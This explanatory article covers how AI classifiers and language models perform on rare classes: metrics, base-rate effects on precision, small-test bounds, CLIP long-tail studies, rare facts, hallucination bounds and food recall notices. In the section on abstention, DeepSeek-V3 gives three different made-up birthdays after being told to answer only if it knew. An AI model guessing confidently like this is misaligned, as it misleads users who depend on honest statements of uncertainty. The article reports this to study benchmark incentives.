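# Rare categories and the reliability of large AI models

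## What counts as a rare class and how reliability on it is measured

Developers train large pretrained models on very large, general collections of text or images, then apply them to many narrower tasks. One of the most common is classification, in which the model assigns a message, photograph or scan to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Most real data are long-tailed, meaning that a few common classes hold most of the examples and many rare classes hold very few. A model's average performance over all cases therefore mostly reflects the common classes, so a good average is little evidence of reliability on the rare ones.

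Suppose a test has 990 harmless cases and 10 dangerous ones. A model that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate but misses every dangerous case. Averaging its accuracy on the two classes, 100% and 0%, gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A second model finds 9 of the 10 dangerous cases and raises 30 false alarms among the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 96.9%, but its per-class average is 93%. The second model is the better choice wherever a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, but choosing by overall accuracy would select the first.

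### Rare where?

A class can be rare in the pretraining data, in the labelled data that developers use for a particular task, or among the cases people use the model on after it is deployed. A class that is rare in one of these is often not rare in another.

The night snake is rare in pretraining data. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted how many captions in LAION, a public web-scale set of captioned images, refer to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The night snake came out among the rarest. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reaches 60–80% accuracy across ImageNet and less than 10% on night snakes. Yet ImageNet gives its classes roughly similar numbers of labelled photographs, so someone who looked only at the labels would not call this class rare. (CLIP's own training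 data are private, so the LAION count is a stand-in for what it contained.)

The reverse happens in ImageNet-LT, where some classes are rare in the labelled data but not necessarily on the web. Researchers made it by thinning ImageNet to between 1,280 and 5 training images per class, choosing at random which classes would be large and which small (*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, 2019). Researchers usually call a class "few-shot" if it has fewer than 20 training images and "many-shot" if it has 100 or more. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on these classes zero-shot, without giving it any labelled examples. It scored 67.9% on the classes with many labelled images and 66.0% on those with few. On Places365-LT, a similar dataset of scenes, CLIP did better on the label-rare classes,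 scoring 45.5% against 36.6%.

Melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, is rare among patients but not in labelled data. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released 10,015 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, and 1,113 (11%) show melanoma. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial classifier on patients at a London hospital and found 8 melanomas among 789 lesions, about 1%. Those patients already had a suspicious lesion, so the share in the general population must be lower.

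Events that are rare in life can be common in text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Because people seldom write down what everyone already knows, text over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022). A model may therefore have seen many descriptions of an event that hardly ever happens.

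A class can be rare without being critical. Of the seven classes in HAM10000, melanoma is the second most common, while the two rarest, dermatofibromas (115 images) and vascular lesions (142 images), are benign. A model could do badly on the rarest classes and cause little harm beyond some unnecessary biopsies, or do well on them and still miss cancers. An average over the rare classes does not distinguish these cases, which is a reason to report a separate score for each critical class.

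### Recall, precision and macro-F1

The standard measures are calculated from three counts for each class. True positives (TP) are members of the class that the model correctly identifies, false negatives (FN) are members it misses, and false positives (FP) are cases from other classes that it wrongly assigns to the class.

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

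Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of a class's true members that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a class with 10 cases counts as much as one with 990. Accuracy instead counts every case equally.

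$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}} \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct cases}}{\text{all cases}}$$

For the two imaginary models above, the measures come out as follows.

| | Labels everything harmless | Finds 9 of 10, with 30 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.9% |
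| Recall, dangerous class | 0% | 90% |
| Precision, dangerous class | 0% by convention (no alarms) | 23% |
| Average recall | 50% | 93% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Published macro-F1 scores need careful reading because the name refers to two formulas. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that some researchers average the per-class F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one as much as 0.5 higher. In one of their examples, two classes each have an F1 of about 0.02, but the second formula gives 0.50. The inflation is greatest for models that over-predict some classes and under-predict others, a typical failure on imbalanced data. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores.

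### Why most alarms for a rare class can be false

Recall does not depend on how common a class is in the test. Precision does, and heavily. Write π for prevalence (the share of real cases that belong to the class), r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of non-members that the model flags. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a class has a prevalence of 0.1%, a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 9%. Among 100,000 cases, 100 belong to the class and the model finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct. Perfect recall would barely change the precision, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

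On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same model would have a precision of 99%. Test sets with extra rare cases are therefore fine for measuring recall, but they give a misleading precision unless it is recalculated for the class's prevalence where the model is used.

In the trial by Marsden and colleagues, 67 of 789 lesions were malignant (8.5%), and the device had a recall of 91.0% and a false-alarm rate of 16.8%. The formula gives a precision of 33.5%, as reported. If the same two rates held in a population where 1% of lesions were malignant, precision would fall to about 5%. Prevalence is similarly low in community screening for oral cancer. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* cites 0.9% to 2.2% for lesions that need referral, and treats low precision in this setting as a reason to use the model to set the order in which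 specialists examine cases.

### What a small test can establish

A rare class usually has few test cases, and a clean result on few cases is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and solve for the highest failure rate still compatible with the result:

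$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For n = 10 this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that truly fails on a quarter of the rare cases will pass a ten-case test without a single error more than once in twenty tries. For larger n, roughly above 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in 100 cases leaves room for a rate of about 3%. (These are one-sided bounds. The two-sided interval that some papers report uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, and gives 31% for ten cases.)

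In the London trial, for example, the device found all 8 melanomas at the settings then in live clinical use, but that result on its own is compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. At the trial's main setting, it labelled one of the eight benign, which raises the upper bound to 47% by the same method. Several of the trial's investigators work for the company that makes the device, but the bounds are wide because there were only eight melanomas.

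*KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on requirements for a medical language corpus, calculates how many critical cases are needed to show that recall is above 91%. If true recall is 95%, 365 cases give an 80% chance of showing this. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 365 critical cases by random sampling would mean going through about 365,000 cases. The critical cases must also be independent. The rows in that corpus come from a small stock of seed phrases, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows. Repeat photographs of one skin lesion also reduce the effective sample size.

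The difficulty gets worse as the failure gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, on AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful output, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, all 520 clean prompts multiply those odds by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that such tests can still support claims about fairly frequent failures, and that a laboratory can calculate in advance which claims a test could support.

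### Three comparisons

A low score on a rare class may come from the class's rarity, ambiguity, the difficulty of the class, or how the test was scored. Three comparisons help separate these explanations, and they are not interchangeable.

Comparing rare with common classes within one model shows whether there is a performance gap, but not what causes it. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) groups questions about species by how often the species appears in a source catalogue. Average scores fall from 0.50 for the most frequent group to 0.34 and then 0.19, and the order is the same for all twenty model configurations. This pattern is not enough to prove the paper's claim that prevalence in the training data controls difficulty, because rarely catalogued species may also be harder to photograph or to tell from their relatives, which would lower the scores of all twenty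 configurations.

The gap between common and rare classes can also depend on the measure. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tests ConfliBERT, a language model pretrained on texts about political conflict. Its false-alarm rate is 3.7% on high-prevalence classes and 0.1% on low-prevalence ones, yet its precision drops from 86% to 74% because of the base-rate effect. Recall is the safer measure for this comparison. It also falls, from 83% to 53%, so the model finds a smaller share of the rare events.

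Rare classes sometimes score only slightly lower than common ones. In *Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (2026), a study of cuneiform tablets, the most common class scores 0.12 on a detection measure from 0 to 1 because it is a catch-all for unclear signs. Most of the ten rarest classes score 0.23 to 0.30, not far below the other common classes, though three score much lower.

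Comparing a large model with a simpler method on the same rare class is more practical, because it helps show which one to use. Both are tested on the same cases, so they at least share the difficulty of the class and any wrong reference labels. The conflict study makes this kind of comparison, although its second model, Confli-mBERT, is fine-tuned (further trained on labelled examples) and not a really simple baseline. The two models' F1 scores are close on common classes (0.85 and 0.82) but far apart on rare ones (0.62 and 0.30). This gap does not show in the overall scores, which are 0.83 and 0.80. The comparison cannot establish whether rarity causes the poor results. The paper argues that scarce data is the root problem because neither model does well on rare events, but two poor scores would be just as likely if those events were hard to classify for some other reason. The model that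 scores higher may also still be unreliable. A fair comparison also requires similar false-alarm rates, since a method can always raise its recall by flagging more cases, but a test made up only of events that happened has no false alarms to count.

To find the cause, researchers have to hold either exposure or difficulty fixed. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, held exposure fixed by training small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in every class. Recall was 95% for motorcycles and 51% for boys. A 44-point gap can therefore arise when no class is rarer than another in the training data, so a gap of that size between a rare and a common class is not by itself evidence that rarity matters.

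Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by varying the number of examples for the same classes, or by comparing those classes before and after training on unequal numbers of examples. Chen and colleagues' results allow the second comparison. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's gap between label-common and label-rare classes on ImageNet-LT was 1.8 points. After fine-tuning on the unequal data, with a correction for class size, both groups had improved but the gap had grown to 6.4 points (79.7% against 73.3%). Because the classes were the same, the additional 4.6 points are reasonable evidence that label rarity had an effect.

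A model's uncertainty about a class is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it can also reflect how many examples the model had. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) uses this uncertainty during training to measure difficulty, and reports that difficulty is independent of class size in a thinned version of CIFAR-10. However, its easy classes, airplanes and cars, are also the two largest in the usual construction of that dataset. Exposure in pretraining is even harder to isolate, because retraining a large model with and without one class is expensive and the original data are often private. Chen and colleagues had to estimate class frequencies in CLIP's pretraining data from the model's behaviour on a validation set.

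## Concepts that seldom appear in the training data of image and language models

Retraining a large model is expensive, so most of the evidence on rarity in pretraining data comes from estimating how often a concept appears in the data and comparing that count with the model's accuracy on the concept. For image models, this method has produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. The evidence on language models includes a retraining experiment and a mathematical lower bound on certain errors.

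### How CLIP puts a name to an image

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. It is trained on images from the web and their captions. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of these pairs, then adjusts both networks so that each image's vector moves closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions. Nobody labels the images or fixes a list of classes in advance.

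To classify an image zero-shot, a user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a tiger", and the text network turns the result into a vector. (Researchers often average the vectors from 80 such templates.) The prediction is the class whose vector lies closest to the image's:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the vector for image x and g(tₖ) is the vector for the name of class k. The model learns what a night snake looks like only during pretraining, so if it fails to recognise one, a plausible cause is that too few pretraining captions mention night snakes.

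### Counting a concept in web-scale data

Searching captions for "tiger" misses those that use the name *Panthera tigris* and picks up tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. To deal with both problems, Parashar and colleagues used ChatGPT to list synonyms for each class name, searched the captions for all of them, and then used Llama 2 to check whether each match referred to the concept as defined. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the accepted captions in a small validation set were correct. The method needs only text, which for the LAION-400M dataset takes up about 60 gigabytes instead of 10 terabytes. It cannot detect objects that appear in an image but not in its caption.

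In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched images as well as captions for each concept. They indexed the captions by word, ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on the images, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and caption had no concept in common. Concept frequencies were nevertheless similar across four of the datasets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, which gives some support to using LAION as a stand-in for CLIP's private training data.

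### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency

The night snake is one of more than ten ImageNet classes on which CLIP scores below 10%. To compare rare and common classes more generally, Parashar and colleagues used OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP models trained on public data, and treated the least frequent fifth of the classes in each test dataset as rare. The version trained on LAION-400M scored 64.8% on common ImageNet classes and 55.2% on rare ones. Across nine datasets the gap was wider, at 65.7% against 52.5%.

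Udandarao and colleagues studied 34 models, of which 10 were CLIP models and 24 generated images from text. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, grouped them by frequency in the pretraining data, and averaged performance within each group. For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

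Suppose a model scores 30% on a concept with 100 matching pairs and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. It will score 40% with 1,000 pairs, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000, so doubling its accuracy takes a thousand times as much data. Another 900 pairs would add 10 points for a concept with 100, but only 0.04 points for one with 100,000. If this pattern held exactly, collecting examples of rare concepts would be a much better use of effort than collecting more of everything. A dataset ten times as large with the same mix would raise accuracy on every concept by 10 points and leave the gap between rare and common ones unchanged.

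Training on more data has slightly narrowed the performance gap between common and rare concepts. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M, and the OpenCLIP model trained on it scored 5.8 points higher on rare ImageNet classes and 3.2 points higher on common ones than the model trained on LAION-400M.

A frequent concept is also more likely to have pretraining images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million image–text pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and analysed a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs. Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder to recognise for other reasons.

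The same team built a test called "Let It Wag!" from the 290 least frequent concepts, which include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images from the web, with labels checked by hand. All forty CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Because the two tests contain different concepts and different photographs, the drop reflects differences in difficulty as well as rarity. The drop was smaller for more capable models. Among the high-capacity ones, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and this trend is a reason to expect smaller gaps in stronger models.

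### Why frequency predicts little about a single class

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ranked the ImageNet classes by frequency in the training data and by model accuracy, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The agreement was much weaker for CLIP than for supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images with a fixed list of classes. CLIP's already weak agreement fell further as its pretraining data grew.

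Their results for a model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, show that accuracy can vary widely among rare classes. The researchers found fewer than ten captions for each of 29 ImageNet classes. The model's accuracy on these classes ranged from 0% to 100%, and it scored at least 50% on 12 of them. Potter's wheels and curly-coated retrievers each appeared in a single caption, yet the model recognised 72% of the potter's wheels and 6% of the retrievers. A likely reason is that ImageNet has many dogs but little else that looks like a potter's wheel. The model even scored 48% on the kuvasz, a dog breed for which the researchers found no captions, though they acknowledge that their search may have missed some.

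To find out where the robustness comes from, Wen and colleagues ran roughly 400 training experiments on smaller datasets whose images had both captions and ImageNet labels. They kept the image network and most training details the same for CLIP and supervised learning, and varied one factor at a time.

The most informative experiment varied how many classes compete during training. A supervised classifier compares each image with all 1,000 classes at every step, so common classes keep pushing down the scores of rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch. In one of the small datasets, a batch of 1,024 images covered about 600 classes, and a batch of web-scale data covers a far smaller share of all concepts. When the researchers made a supervised classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the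 level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a single change reproduced the effect in a different kind of model. The mechanism also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning CLIP on unequal labelled data widened the gap between common and rare classes.

Captions made from an image's original title, description and tags gave higher accuracy and less bias than captions that only named the class. Larger datasets, more varied images within each class, and captions about concepts outside the test also reduced the bias, while extreme imbalance increased it.

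In a harsher test, the researchers cut some classes to one training image or none. CLIP trained from scratch on these data failed on those classes, but it did well when the researchers gave it a fixed text network from a full-scale CLIP model. That network's own pretraining data probably included the missing class names, so this result does not show that CLIP can recognize a concept without having been exposed to it.

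The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In Wen and colleagues' appendix, accuracy is still lower on average for rare classes, but it varies widely from class to class. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over groups of concepts, which removes that variation, so their averages can rise steadily with frequency even if the link is weak for single classes. The two papers also make different comparisons, since Wen and colleagues call CLIP robust relative to supervised learning, and mainly on ImageNet. They found a stronger link between frequency and accuracy on birds, flowers and satellite images.

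The cause is more disputed. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the results mainly to frequency, whereas Wen and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining failures come from difficulty and ambiguity. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no amount of data will teach a model to tell them apart reliably. The classes on which large CLIP models fail also have vectors that are well separated from those of most other classes, and the models confuse them with a few near neighbours. Both causes probably contribute, and the same uncertainty arises with rare diseases, where low exposure is only one possible reason for poor accuracy. Low frequency is a warning sign for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular class, but knowing the frequency does not replace testing the model on that class.

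### Changing the name and retrieving examples

Sometimes a model has seen plenty of examples of a concept under a different name. REAL-Prompt, the first version of Parashar and colleagues' remedy, REAL, replaces each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the pretraining captions. For example, it replaces "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION. An automatic filter discards synonyms that are too close to another class, such as "big cat" for a tiger when "tabby cat" is also a class. Using a more common synonym can also help image generators. Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns when asked for a thorn apple, which is a flower, but drew the right plant when asked for a datura.

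REAL-Linear, the second version, also uses the pretraining images. It works as follows:

1. Search the pretraining captions for every synonym of every class.
2. Rank the matches by how similar their captions are to the class name and its synonyms, and keep the same number of images for each class, typically 500.
3. Train a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for these images and the class names, leaving CLIP itself unchanged.
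4. Add the new classifier's weights to those of the REAL-Prompt classifier.

The table gives accuracy for OpenCLIP trained on LAION-400M, with the least frequent fifth of classes again counted as rare.

| Method | ImageNet, common | ImageNet, rare | Nine datasets, common | Nine datasets, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard templates | 64.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| REAL-Prompt | 65.4% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 56.9% |
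| REAL-Linear | 67.8% | 58.9% | 72.5% | 56.0% |

Both versions improve accuracy on rare classes, but only the name change (REAL-Prompt) narrows the gap between common and rare classes in both comparisons. Over the nine datasets, REAL-Linear helps common classes more than rare ones, which widens the gap from 13.2 to 16.5 points, and it scores slightly below REAL-Prompt on rare classes. With the larger LAION-2B model, REAL-Linear does better than REAL-Prompt on rare classes (63.6% against 61.8%) but still widens the gap. One possible reason is that a class with few matching captions has few good images to retrieve, so its images may be worse even when every class gets the same number.

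The name change costs about 10 US cents in ChatGPT queries per 1,000 classes. It averaged 66.0% over eight datasets, compared with 65.5% for REACT, an earlier method that retrieves images and fine-tunes the model on them. REAL-Linear averaged 67.8%. For ImageNet, REAL-Linear needed 6 hours of retrieval, 25 gigabytes of storage and 2 minutes of training, whereas REACT needed 200 hours of retrieval, 10 terabytes of storage and 256 hours of training. Both retrieval methods require access to the pretraining data or a good substitute, which users of a closed model often lack.

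### Rare emotions in newer models

General-purpose models from 2025 also do badly on some uncommon concepts. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on videos of people showing one of eleven emotions, with 45 videos per emotion. They compared these models with HiCMAE and MAE-DFER, two specialised video classifiers fine-tuned on the same dataset's training videos, in which emotions such as contempt and helplessness are rare. The table gives F1 scores for four emotions and macro-F1 for all eleven.

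| Model | Happiness | Contempt | Disappointment | Helplessness | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, zero-shot | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| HiCMAE | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| MAE-DFER | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

All four models do worse on the rare emotions than on happiness. The specialised classifiers are not consistently better on the rare ones. Gemini received no labelled examples, but it has the highest scores for contempt and disappointment.

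The evidence that rarity in pretraining causes the gap is weaker. The models' pretraining data are private, so Agarwal and colleagues used the frequency of each emotion word in English-language books as a proxy. This frequency correlated with F1 at 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen, but the analysis covered only eleven emotions, and word counts in books are a very indirect measure of how often emotions appear in captioned images or videos.

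Agarwal and colleagues also point to the direction of the errors. Qwen labelled 26 of the 45 contempt videos neutral, but only one neutral video as contempt. They argue that if the two were just hard to tell apart, the errors would run in both directions. However, Qwen also labelled 18 of the 45 videos of happiness, a common emotion, as neutral, and only one neutral video as happiness. A faint or brief expression of any emotion can look neutral, especially to a model that receives one frame per second, a limitation the paper describes. The errors between disappointment and sadness fit the rarity explanation better. Qwen labelled 12 disappointment videos as sadness, but only 2 sadness videos as disappointment.

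Fine-tuning Qwen on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers for each emotion, raised its macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.32. Its F1 for helplessness rose from 0 to 0.28, partly because it predicted helplessness too often, with a precision of only 20%. F1 fell only for disappointment, from 0.07 to 0.04. The comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning, so it does not separate the effect of balancing the data from the effect of training on any labelled videos.

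### Facts that appear in few documents

Language models may rarely encounter a particular fact in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

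The count is approximate. In a sample of 300 documents the method marked as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, which suggests that of ten counted documents, only about three may state the fact. Counting documents by the question's subject alone is worse. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject-only count did not correlate with accuracy. This is a reason for caution about definitions based on the subject alone, such as the one in *RPDR* (2026), a paper on retrieving information for rare-fact questions.

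Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the link was causal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, and removed every document relevant to those questions from the training data. They trained a second model on the remaining data, about 70% of the original. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had few. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. This is stronger evidence that exposure affects accuracy than any of the comparisons between image classes.

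The paper's forecast about model size has held up less well. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as BLOOM had. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵.) The estimate holds only if nothing but size changes, and developers have since changed the training data, the training methods and the tools that models can use.

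### A lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even with perfect training data, a certain kind of model will unavoidably make some errors about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. The main example is birthdays, because no one can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it to classify statements as true or false by accepting those above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating false statements is at least about twice its classification error rate, measured on equal numbers of true and false statements. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model can classify no better than chance, which means an error rate of one half. Doubling that gives one,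 so nearly every such birthday the model generates will be wrong.

What remains is to estimate how often the model will produce one. The data cannot show directly what is missing from them, but a method due to Alan Turing gives an estimate: the chance that the next example is new is roughly the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, s. With probability of at least 99%,

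$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output, and the share of real text, made up of statements to which the model gives more than a threshold probability.

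If 20 million of 100 million training statements about birthdays are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the lower bound on the error rate is then 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, where the 1.5% is a correction for sample size. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, that correction grows to 11.8% and the bound falls to 7.7%. With 10,000 statements, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. For large datasets the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in the 100-million case would be at most about 20.1%.

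The singleton rate is the share of statements, not of people, that concern someone who appears only once. If 20 million of 100 million statements are each about a different person, and the other 80 million are about one million famous people, then 20 of every 21 people in the data appear once, but the singleton rate is 20%. A model could memorise every birthday in its training data and still make errors about people who do not appear in that data. The bound uses the once-seen facts to estimate how often this will happen, and does not imply that the model must get the once-seen facts themselves wrong.

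The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the others, and written in only one way.
- The training data contain no errors.
- Questions come up in use as often as they do in training.
- The model is well calibrated, which is typical of a base model (one that has finished pretraining but has had no further training) and less so after later training.

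Kalai and colleagues expect the real error rate to be higher if the data contain errors or people can phrase a fact in many ways. Kalai and Vempala presented an earlier version of the theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up that adds new lower bounds, one form of that earlier result gives no information once the training data are too large relative to the number of plausible unseen statements, but a stronger assumption about how likely each fact is removes this limitation.

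Kalai and Vempala's theory explains only part of what Kandpal and colleagues observed. It gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded questions with no relevant documents, so BLOOM failed on facts that had probably appeared several times. Those failures must have some other cause, such as a model that is too small or that did not memorise enough of its training data.

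### What abstention and retrieval change

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never make up a fact. The bound does not rule out such a program because it would not be calibrated in the sense the proof requires.

Language models often guess when they lack the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday scores better on average than not answering, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

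Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question, award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model that is right with probability c, answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 3. Scoring of this kind would make guesses about rare facts costly, but it would not supply the missing facts, and a person would still have to look them up.

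Retrieval can supply rare facts by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the question. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models did better on these than on common ones, reversing the usual pattern. People who had the relevant text showed the same reversal, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles shorter. With an ordinary keyword search that added three paragraphs, the models were still more accurate than without retrieval at every level of frequency, again with the largest gains on rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact. When the search fails, scoring answers only as right or wrong still rewards the model for guessing.

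## Sorting food recall notices by hazard

When a company recalls a food product, a government agency usually publishes a notice, and most notices give a reason, such as *Salmonella*, an undeclared allergen or pieces of glass. Software that sorts these notices by hazard could help inspectors decide which to deal with first. Researchers can count how often each hazard appears in the labelled training data, instead of estimating its frequency from web captions.

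### The notices and their labels

*CICLe* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) released the titles of 7,546 food recall notices in six languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reported on a public contest that used the 6,644 English notices with their full texts. Two experts from Agroknow, the company that collected the notices, assessed each one. The labels divide 10 hazard categories into 261 specific hazards, and 22 product categories into 1,256 specific products.

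Two of the ten hazard categories, allergens (2,426 notices) and biological hazards (2,278), account for 71% of the English notices. The other eight share 1,940. The rarest category, migration, covers substances that pass into food from packaging or containers and has only four English notices. Notices are spread even more unevenly across specific hazards. In the multilingual data, the 248 least common hazards average fewer than ten notices each, and rhodamine B, an industrial dye, has one.

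Some common hazards are more dangerous than rarer ones. *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, which can kill, are among the three most common specific hazards. Fraudulent imports are rarer, and Randl and colleagues consider them a very low risk to health.

The experts labelled the notices using the whole article, but about 13% of titles contain no word that points to the hazard category, so some labels can't be worked out from the title alone. For example, one title labelled *Listeria* mentions only that a company is recalling enoki mushrooms because of a possible health risk. The labels are also open to some dispute. When a senior curator and an independent expert each relabelled 30 titles, their agreement with the existing hazard categories was 0.76 and 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

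### How the contest put the hazard first

The contest had two parts, one for the broad categories and one for the specific labels. In both, the organisers scored each system with

$$S = \frac{F1_{\text{hazard}} + F1_{\text{product, where the hazard is right}}}{2}$$

Both terms are macro-F1 scores, so every class has equal weight. The product term covers only the notices whose hazard the system identified correctly. A system that gets every hazard right and every product wrong scores 0.5, and one that gets every hazard wrong scores 0, even if it gets every product right.

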